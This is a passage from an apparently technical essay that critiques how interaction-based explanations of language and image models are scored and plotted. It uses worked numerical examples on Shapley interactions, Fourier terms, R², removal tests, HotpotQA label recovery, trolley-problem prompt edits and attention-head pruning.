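which is zero only if the sets have no feature in common or one of the effects is zero. In the example, the variances are 0.25 for "never", 1 for "fails", 1 for "impress" and 3 for "never fails". They sum to 5.25, more than twice the variance of the output. The difference comes from the negative covariances between "never fails" and its two words.

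The AND bar for "never fails" is twice as long as the bar for "impress", although the Fourier terms for the two sets each carry 44% of the variance. The bar is longer because the AND effect of "never fails" partly offsets the negative effects of "never" and "fails", while "impress" has no such effects to offset.

Fourier bars can mislead in the opposite direction. An AND effect of 4 among five words becomes 31 Fourier terms, each of size 0.125, plus a constant. A plot of the ten largest terms would probably omit all 31. But the effect adds 4 to the log-odds of the full sentence, which is usually the input the reader cares about most. A Fourier plot should therefore include the explanation's error on the full input.

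### Different bars for the same function

The bar for "never" is −1 in a plot of AND effects and 1 in a plot of Shapley values. Both are correct, because the Shapley value includes half the bonus for "never fails".

A shapiq user could see this reversal by changing the maximum order from 1 to 2. The package's default index, k-SII, gives Shapley values at order 1. At order 2, it scores pairs separately and subtracts half of each pair's score from each member's score. The score for "never" therefore changes from 1 to −1. The same adjustment explains why latitude's bar vanished in shapiq's San Francisco example once the plot included the interaction between latitude and longitude.

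The *Visualization Catalog* makes this mistake. Its code computes a second-order k-SII explanation, extracts the single-feature part and presents it as Shapley values. In the three-word example, this procedure would give −1, −2 and 2, which sum to −1, whereas the Shapley values are 1, 0 and 2. The sentence plot, which shapiq describes as plotting first-order effects, can mislead in a similar way. For a second-order explanation of the example, it would colour both "never" and "fails" as negative and omit the pair that makes the review positive.

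For pairs and larger sets, researchers don't agree on how to extend Shapley values. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, in *SHAP-IQ*, count three definitions that rest on different axioms. The differences can be large when the model has interactions above the order of the plot. Suppose five words add 4 to the output when all are present and otherwise have no effect. Explanations limited to single words and pairs would then have these bars:

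| Index | Each word | Each pair | R² on uniform masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.4 | −1.89 |
| k-SII | −1.2 | 1 | −1.43 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, with a constant of 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

k-SII has the longest bars and the second-lowest R². Three of the plots suggest that each word lowers the output, which no word ever does in this model. A plot of AND effects would have one bar of 4 and an R² of 1.

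Comparing two indices can reveal higher-order interactions, but it can also miss them. The two shapiq pages explain the same house with k-SII and Faith-Shap, and the values for the eight interactions in both printouts differ by at most 0.04, or $4,000. This agreement is only weak evidence that second-order effects are enough, because second-order k-SII and Faith-Shap agree exactly on any function without interactions above order 3, however large its three-way interactions are. The model's trees are four splits deep, so any real difference must come from interactions among four features, and some of the 0.04 could be estimation error.

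The choice of index also matters for the training images that Butler and colleagues display. They treat the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set as features, and the output is how clearly a network gets a test image right after training on a random half of them. For each of 30 test images, they show the pair of training images with the strongest helpful AND effect. But the AND effect of two images is defined for a network trained on only those two, and every network in the experiment was trained on 25,000. Butler and colleagues call their selection rule a heuristic and acknowledge that it fails for one frog, where the images it selects as complementary are redundant pictures of birds.

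A Banzhaf interaction would suit these data better, because it averages the interaction over all contexts instead of assuming that everything else is absent. By Kang and colleagues' conversion, it equals (−2)^|T| F(T). In the three-word example, the Banzhaf interactions are 1 for "never", 0 for "fails", 2 for "impress" and 4 for "never fails". They are in the units of the output, and a positive bar for a single word means the word raises the output on average. Dividing a bar's value by 2^|T| and squaring the result gives the variance of the Fourier term. For most plots, a good compromise would be to draw the Banzhaf interactions and print each one's share of the variance beside it.

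### A score for 200 terms beside a plot of ten

An R² printed next to a plot usually measures a much longer list of terms than the plot shows, though readers will naturally take it as a score for the plot. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms before its score levels off, and a plot with 200 bars would be hard to read. shapiq's house explanation has 36 interactions, but the printout lists only nine.

How much of the score belongs to the ten strongest terms depends on how quickly the coefficients decline. If 200 exact Fourier terms have an R² of 0.9, the ten largest could have any of these scores:

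| Size of the coefficients | R² of the ten largest |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0.05 |
| Proportional to 1/√rank | 0.45 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 0.85 |

Butler and colleagues found that R² rose steadily as they kept more of SPEX's strongest terms, for both film reviews and captioned images. The slower declines are therefore more plausible for those inputs, and if they occur, the ten terms in a plot would score well below the printed value.

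The remedy is to rescore the plotted subset. The experimenter predicts the outputs on the test masks using only the plotted interactions, their displayed coefficients and a stated constant, then computes R² again. This takes a few lines of code and no new model runs. Zhang and colleagues score their 100 strongest effects this way, so their score of 0.997 applies to those 100, and a plot with fewer bars has to be scored separately.

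Rescoring matters most for AND effects, where adding a strong bar can lower R². In the three-word example, the scores change as follows when the bars enter one at a time:

| Bars in the plot | AND effects | AND effects with an added intercept | Fourier terms and constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never fails" | −0.11 | 0 | 0.44 |
| and "impress" | −0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| and "fails" | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
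| and "never" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the AND effects unchanged, the two-bar plot scores lower than the one-bar plot. It predicts 6 for the full sentence, but the model outputs 3. "Fails" has an AND effect of −2, the same size as the effect of "impress". If the plot used "fails" as its second bar instead, R² would be 0.33. A plot of the "top two" effects could therefore score −0.56 or 0.33, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

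If the score for the plotted subset is low, the author can add bars until it is acceptable or print it beside the score for all terms, such as "10 terms, R² = 0.45; all 200 terms, R² = 0.90". Muschalik and colleagues warn that too many higher-order interactions can overload readers and lead them to misinterpret the explanation, so it is often better to print both scores, which show readers how much the plot leaves out.

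A score reported near a plot may measure the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness. In their guide to reading network plots, Muschalik and colleagues report an R² of 80% for the random forest whose prediction they explain. This R² measures how well the forest predicts house prices. A surrogate's R² against the forest's own predictions could be any value up to 1.

### Effects that cancel

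Strong positive and negative effects can largely cancel out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a model's output for a film review that begins "I have never forgot this movie". The words "never", "forgot" and "this" and their combinations have seven scores, which sum to 1.12, while their absolute values sum to 5.73. The strongest combination has a score of 1.99, about twice the model's output of 0.99.

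The fraction η in Zhang and colleagues' bound on salient effects measures how much of the effects' total size remains after positive and negative effects cancel. For each order, they sum the signed AND effects and take the absolute value, then do the same for the OR effects. They add up these absolute values and divide by the sum of the absolute sizes of all effects to get η. In the three-word example, the single-word AND effects sum to −1, the only pair effect is 4, and the absolute sizes sum to 9, so η = (1 + 4) / 9 ≈ 0.56.

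The August 2026 study reports a mean η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, which means that on average 62% and 75% of the total effect size cancelled. If all effects had the same type and order, an η of 0.376 would mean 69 units of positive effects for every 31 units of negative ones. The study describes the cancellation as limited because η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers. The cancellation may be limited enough for the study's bound on the number of interactions, but it is a lot for someone who reads a long bar as a large contribution to the output.

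Effects that cancel on the full input can still change the output when some words are masked. If one word adds 3 and another subtracts 3, their sum is 0 when both are present, but together they give the output a variance of 4.5. In their paper on fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues classify most of the interactions that fine-tuning removes as noise because their positive and negative effects largely cancel, they tend to involve many words, and they seldom appear in other language models. The first reason is weak by itself. In the three-word example, the negative effects of "never" and "fails" partly cancel the positive effect of the pair, and all three are real. Dropping the supposed noise from the surrogate and computing R² again would test whether those interactions helped predict the original model's output.

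Bars that sum effects by order also don't show how many effects they contain. A bar of height 10 for single-word effects could represent one word with an effect of 10, with a variance of 25, or ten words with effects of 1 each, with a combined variance of 2.5.

η can also miss cancellation entirely, because it only compares effects of the same type and order. For any two words, the AND term plus the OR term equals the sum of the two single-word terms. An experimenter can therefore add 5 to the AND and OR effects of "never fails" and subtract 5 from the effects of "never" and "fails" without changing any prediction:

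| | Original list | Inflated list |
|---|---|---|
| "Never", "fails", "impress" | −1, −2, 2 | −6, −7, 2 |
| "Never fails", AND and OR | 4 and 0 | 9 and 5 |
| Sum of absolute sizes | 9 | 29 |
| η | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| R² | 1 | 1 |

The inflated list has far more cancellation but a higher η. Zhang and colleagues' extraction minimizes the sum of absolute sizes, so it would not choose this list if the optimizer worked properly. For lists from other methods, a better check is the variance of the surrogate's predictions divided by the sum of its terms' individual variances. This ratio is 0.43 for the original list and 0.05 for the inflated one. It is always 1 for Fourier terms under uniform masks. When the ratio is far below 1, readers should not interpret the bars one by one.

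### Bars without a scale

Authors often normalize strengths before plotting them. When Zhang and colleagues track interactions during training, they divide the sums for each order by a constant Z so that the growth of the model's outputs doesn't dominate the plot. That is reasonable for comparing orders, but the plot then no longer indicates whether the interactions have any practical effect. (As printed, the formula for Z adds up effects with their signs, which would make Z very small if they cancelled. Presumably it should use absolute sizes.)

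Dividing every output in the three-word example by 1,000 would leave a normalized plot unchanged and R² at 1, because neither depends on scale. But the strongest interaction would then add only 0.004 to the log-odds, which changes a probability of 50% by 0.1 percentage points. shapiq's SI graph, a type of network plot, also lets the user multiply the sizes by any factor, so graphs drawn with different factors can't be compared by eye.

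Printing the standard deviation of the model's output in its original units solves this for a single input. For a series of plots, the author should also give the constant used to normalize each one. If the output is in log-odds, converting the strongest interaction into a change in probability on the full input would help readers who don't think in log-odds.

### Strong terms in a surrogate that fits badly

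A bad surrogate is hardest to spot when its plot is clear. If a surrogate reproduces the model exactly, doubling every Fourier coefficient except the constant keeps the order, signs and relative lengths of the bars the same but lowers R² from 1 to 0. Tripling them lowers it to −3. Longer bars here mean a worse explanation, and if the plot is normalized, all three versions look identical.

Muschalik and colleagues provide less artificial examples. They built functions with a single AND interaction among four to eight features and explained them with Shapley values, which split the interaction equally among its members. A plot would therefore have a few bars of equal length that sum exactly to the output. R², weighted in much the same way as in SHAP, was as follows:

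| Features in the interaction | R² of the Shapley values |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −0.10 |
| 6 | −0.28 |
| 8 | −0.57 |

On machine-learning tasks, the scores ranged from 0.66 for an image classifier to −1.62 for a model of house prices. The house-price explanation was of the model's accuracy over many houses, not of a single prediction. Adding pairwise interactions improved the scores considerably. The weighting resembles the one that defines Shapley values, so the low scores can't be the result of testing Shapley values with masks they were not designed for.

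Expressing strengths as percentages can make a bad surrogate look complete. Dividing each squared coefficient by the sum over the surrogate's own terms gives percentages that always add up to 100%, even if the surrogate has an R² of 0.5. If the divisor is instead the variance of the model's output on the test masks, and the coefficients are accurate, that surrogate's percentages add up to about 50%, and the plot can show the remainder as a bar labelled "unexplained".

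A good faithfulness score on one task doesn't show that plots from another task are faithful. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX's faithfulness with at least 2 × n × log₂(n) masks. Their training-data plots used only 0.38 × n × log₂(n), because they reused 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained. The strongest pairs in these plots may still be real, but the R² from the other experiments is not evidence for them. Testing the surrogate on some of the 300,000 networks held out from fitting would provide a faithfulness score for the training-data plots.

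## Testing the interactions by other means

A surrogate with a high R² on random masks predicts what a model does when about half the input is missing. Most users don't need to know that, and are more likely to want to know which few words a decision depends on, or whether rewording a prompt would fix a mistake. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, and only if it predicts their effects to within a stated tolerance. Random masking is one such family. Others include removing a few chosen words, swapping in synonyms and switching off parts of the network. An explanation that predicts the effects of one family well may not do so for the others.

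### Removing the features that should matter most

Kang and colleagues use the surrogate to choose r features, mask them, and measure how far the model's output moves:

Rem(r) = |f(full) − f(S*)| / |f(full)|,

where S* is the input with r features masked for which the surrogate predicts the largest change. In the three-word example, the full output is 3. The table compares the actual changes with those predicted by the Shapley values (1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for "impress").

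| Words masked | Actual change | Change predicted by the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 3 | 1 |
| "Fails" | 2 | 0 |
| "Impress" | 2 | 2 |
| "Never", "fails" | 1 | 1 |
| "Never", "impress" | 5 | 3 |
| "Fails", "impress" | 4 | 2 |

When r is 1, a surrogate with all the interactions selects "never" and scores 1, while the Shapley values select "impress" and score 0.67. When r is 2, both select "never" and "impress" and score 1.67, even though the Shapley values predict a change of 3 and the actual change is 5. The removal score depends only on which features the surrogate selects, so an experimenter should also report the predicted and actual changes.

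Features can be chosen by sorting when each has its own score, but interactions require a search over sets of features. A 300-word review has about 40 trillion possible sets of 7 words. Butler and colleagues convert the Fourier terms to AND effects and give each word and each effect a yes-or-no variable, constrained so that an effect is on exactly when all its words are present. Standard integer programming software then finds the best set in much less time than it takes to run the language model on the training masks.

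Interactions help most when features are redundant. Suppose sentences A and B both state the answer to a question, so removing either changes nothing but removing both lowers the output by 4. A third sentence, C, contributes 1. Removing C lowers the output most if only one sentence can be removed, while removing A and B lowers it most if two can. Single-sentence scores fitted to uniform masks are 2, 2 and 1, so following them would mean removing A or B first, which wouldn't change the output. No ranking of the sentences gets both choices right. This is also a problem for deletion curves, a common test in which the experimenter removes sentences in order of importance and tracks the probability of the original answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses these curves and treats a smaller area under the curve as higher faithfulness.

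On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as methods that fit all pairs, and it beat every competing method on the two question-answering datasets at that length. On longer inputs, it beat the single-feature methods. ProxySPEX chose more influential features than LASSO on all four of its datasets, by over 20% according to Butler and colleagues. With the same number of masks, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews.

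These results complement R² because they concern nearly complete inputs, which random masks rarely cover. The test is also hard because the search picks the masked input with the surrogate's most extreme prediction, which may be extreme because it is wrong.

The size of the score is hard to interpret, however. Adding 5 to every output in the three-word example changes no interaction, but it lowers the score for removing "never" from 1 to 0.38. On a 2025 conference poster by Kang and colleagues, the scores for film reviews are roughly 0.8 to 2.2, so the change was often larger than the original logit. The scores for question answering are only about 0.003 to 0.014. If an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1, a change of 1% moves their typical probability from 90.5% to 90.4%. It would be odd if removing the seven most important sentences or words did so little, so perhaps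 the plotted scores have a different scale or zero point from the formula. As plotted, the scores support a ranking of the methods, but not the claim that the chosen features had a large effect on the answers.

### Comparing with random removal

Removing almost anything changes the output somewhat, so even words chosen at random can have a removal score that looks high. In the three-word example, masking two words at random gives an average removal score of 1.11, compared with 1.67 for the best pair.

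Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. They tested attention-based and gradient-based single-token scores in seven language models. When they deleted the other tokens, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, but six of those 18 were above 47%, which is close to chance.

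The result can also depend on how the experimenter removes words. For one Llama model on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, and 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. Across all 28 combinations tested with attention scores, changing the method moved five across the 55% threshold that they use for positive evidence. They did not test interaction explanations, but the same comparison would be easy to add to a removal test and would add 50 model runs for each value of r.

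A low removal score doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong either. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how well a model can produce its original text from the selected sentences alone, and how much the text degrades without them. The degradation was limited for every method, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. If a model can answer a question from its training, removing the sentence that states the answer may change very little, and a faithful explanation should give that sentence a small score.

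### Recovering the sentences that people marked

In the HotpotQA dataset, people labeled the sentences needed to answer each question. For example, a reader needs two sentences to work out which day of the week a magazine comes out, given that it nominated George Rainsford for a Best Actor award in 2017. One sentence states that the nomination was for the TV Choice Awards, and the other that *TV Choice* goes on sale every Tuesday.

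Kang and colleagues measure how well the r strongest interactions match these labels:

Recovery@r = (1/r) Σ |A ∩ T(i)| / |T(i)|, for i from 1 to r,

where A is the set of labelled sentences and T(i) is the set of sentences in the i-th strongest interaction. An interaction between one labelled sentence and one unlabelled sentence therefore counts as ½. With r = 10, SPEX had a higher recovery rate than the third-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. On the poster, its lead is 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points for 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 model runs, on an axis that ends at 30%. For a longer question with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

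A rate of 30% is better than it sounds. With two labelled sentences out of 24, random interactions would score about 8%. A perfect score is impossible with ten interactions, because two sentences form only three sets (each one alone and the pair). The other seven interactions must include an unlabelled sentence, which limits a method with interactions of up to three sentences to 77%. But the formula doesn't penalize omissions, so with r = 1, a method that lists only the sentence about Tuesday gets a perfect score.

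The larger problem is that the labels record what a person needs to answer the question, which may not be what the model used. A model might pick "Tuesday" because it is the only day of the week in the text. A faithful explanation would then leave out the sentence about Rainsford, while an unfaithful one could match the labels perfectly. The recovery rate therefore tests plausibility at least as much as faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness applies to it.

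Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between win rates and overlap with words that people had marked as important (the absolute correlation was below 0.04 for each of three models). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14. Their result concerns single tokens on one dataset, but it is a good reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

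The labels would be more useful if the experimenter first checked that the model depends on the labelled sentences. This takes two or three model runs per question, masking one sentence each time. If the answer becomes much less likely each time, the model needs all of those sentences, and a faithful explanation should include them. Computing recovery only on such questions would come much closer to measuring faithfulness.

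### Editing the trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a track where it kills one. In the harmless version that Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, the reader is standing near the lever but hasn't stretched yet, so pulling it might cause strain. The model has to answer "True" or "False" to the claim that the reader should not pull the lever. Pulling it would help nobody, so the correct answer is "True", but GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

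According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error, while the last sentence, about the strain, helped the model answer correctly. SPEX instead linked both occurrences to "pulling" and "lever" in a negative interaction. In their 2026 article on SPEX and ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

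This is good evidence that the four words together contribute to the error, and that SHAP's top two words alone don't account for it. It is weaker evidence for a four-way interaction, because the comparison needs two more edits. One would replace only "pulling" and "lever". If that also fixed the answer, an interaction with "trolley" wouldn't be needed to explain the error. The other would replace four different words, since any rewording might make the puzzle look less like the famous one.

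The small effect of replacing "trolley" also fits slightly poorly with SPEX's explanation, since this edit should have removed the whole AND effect. Perhaps "tram" preserved the effect because it keeps most of the meaning of "trolley", which a mask would remove. Or the AND effect may have disappeared while other effects kept the answer wrong. Measuring the edits in log-odds, which the surrogate predicts, would help distinguish these explanations, because the log-odds can change a lot while the failure rate stays high.

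Kang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. If the 20.8% also comes from 1,000 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

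The deletion supports the SPEX explanation that the last sentence misled the model, an effect that isn't obvious from reading the prompt. It doesn't test the interaction among the three words, because it removed them along with the rest of the sentence. The model was still wrong 79.2% of the time after the deletion, so most of the error must have another cause. If accuracy reflects the probability of "True", the deletion raised the log-odds of that answer by about 0.67. Comparing this number with the surrogate's prediction for the shortened prompt would test the size of the effect as well as its direction.

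The last sentence apparently helped GPT-4o mini and hurt Llama, so an explanation based only on human intuition would be wrong about one of them. An easy further check would be to delete the sentence for GPT-4o mini as well, which should lower accuracy if the SHAP attribution is correct.

### Interactions that recur

Zhang and colleagues argue in their August 2026 study that the transfer of interactions between inputs and between models shows that interactions are faithful. To measure transfer between inputs, they divided each of 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the hair, and did the same with 100 motorbikes. For each group, they made a dictionary of the 100 most frequent salient interactions. On average, the dictionary covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

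Nine features have 1,024 possible AND and OR effects, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10%. Choosing the 100 most frequent effects after seeing the data would raise this to about 22% if every face had 50 salient interactions picked at random. The reported figures are much higher, but only 90 of the possible effects involve single parts or pairs. If most salient interactions are of this kind, a dictionary of 100 can hold nearly all of them, whether or not the model treats different faces alike. The measure also ignores signs, so an interaction that raises the output for one face and lowers it for another still counts as recurring.

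Zhang and colleagues tested whether interactions transfer between models by comparing two pairs of language models. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Sharing was most common for single words and pairs. They chose target tokens that both models ranked first, which probably raised the overlap. They also trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the total strength of single-feature effects was shared between the copies, compared with 32.75% for interactions among six features.

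Recurrence is evidence that an interaction is stable rather than an accident of one extraction, which matters because different AND-OR lists can fit the same outputs. But artefacts can also be stable. If every model responds to a grey patch over the eyes as it would to sunglasses, the resulting interactions will recur across faces and models, although they come from the patch. Even a method that ignored the model and always listed the eyes and nose would have perfect transfer.

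Faithful interactions don't have to recur either. If one copy of a classifier has memorized an odd combination of six features, a faithful explanation of that copy should include it even though the other copy lacks it. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they attribute overfitting to higher-order interactions that don't generalize. In their paper on fine-tuning, they similarly call an interaction generalizable if a language model with a different architecture has it with the same sign, and treat many of the others as learned noise. Those claims only make sense if the interactions that fail to transfer are also real properties of the model. Transfer therefore indicates which interactions reflect widely shared patterns, but checking whether an interaction is faithful requires a test on the model's own outputs.

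### Pruning attention heads

Features can also be parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues studied attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. They took 96 heads at a time, from three layers near the start, middle or end of the model. They masked a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history.

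They measured this accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours per group of layers, and fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results. They then used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on another 111 questions. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO at every level of pruning tested. The ProxySPEX models also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. In their 2026 article, Butler and colleagues add that pruning with ProxySPEX can make a model more accurate than the unpruned one.

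This is a more practical test than R², because the surrogate has to find a combination of heads that works on new questions. But the test set has only 111 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points at 70% accuracy, so a gain of a few points over the unpruned model could be luck. The consistent lead over LASSO across layers and pruning levels is more convincing, although all those comparisons use the same questions.

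Butler and colleagues also report that heads contribute mostly independently in the early layers, while interactions, particularly within a layer, account for more of the variance in later ones. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't read each other's output, so an interaction between them has to arise later in the computation or from how the experimenter measures the result. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the evidence for the correct answer, and the model needs 1.5 to choose it. Accuracy is then 0 with either head alone and 1 with both, which gives an AND effect of 1 even though the heads' contributions to the evidence are additive.

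The masking procedure can create interactions too. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues scale up the layer's combined output to compensate. If half of a layer's 32 heads remain, they double it. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer remain, so the scaling itself makes heads in the same layer interact. This may account for some of the interactions, but it can't easily explain why they increase with depth, since the same scaling applies in every layer.

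### Why these tests don't show how the model computes

Three programs could produce the eight outputs of the three-word example. One could detect the phrase "never fails" and add 4 to the effects of the single words. Another could check whether the number of words present from that pair is odd or even, as in the Fourier form. A third could look up the answer in a table with eight rows. R² and the removal test would give the same results for all three, because both use only the outputs.

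Editing the input can narrow down which programs the model might be running. The program with the table would have no entry for "rarely fails to impress", while a program that had learned how negation works might handle it correctly. But many programs would still agree on any finite set of edits. Finding the same interaction across inputs or models doesn't solve this, since two models can compute the same interaction differently. Pruning intervenes inside the model, but it only keeps or removes each head and measures only the final accuracy. It can show that a head matters, but not what information the head carries or which later components use it.

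Butler and colleagues accept this limit and describe ProxySPEX as a way to find out which combinations of inputs matter. They leave the question of how the model computes with those inputs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. To test whether a model has a detector for "never fails", a researcher could look for an internal signal that is active only when the phrase is present, then switch that signal on in a review without the phrase and see whether the log-odds rise by about 4.
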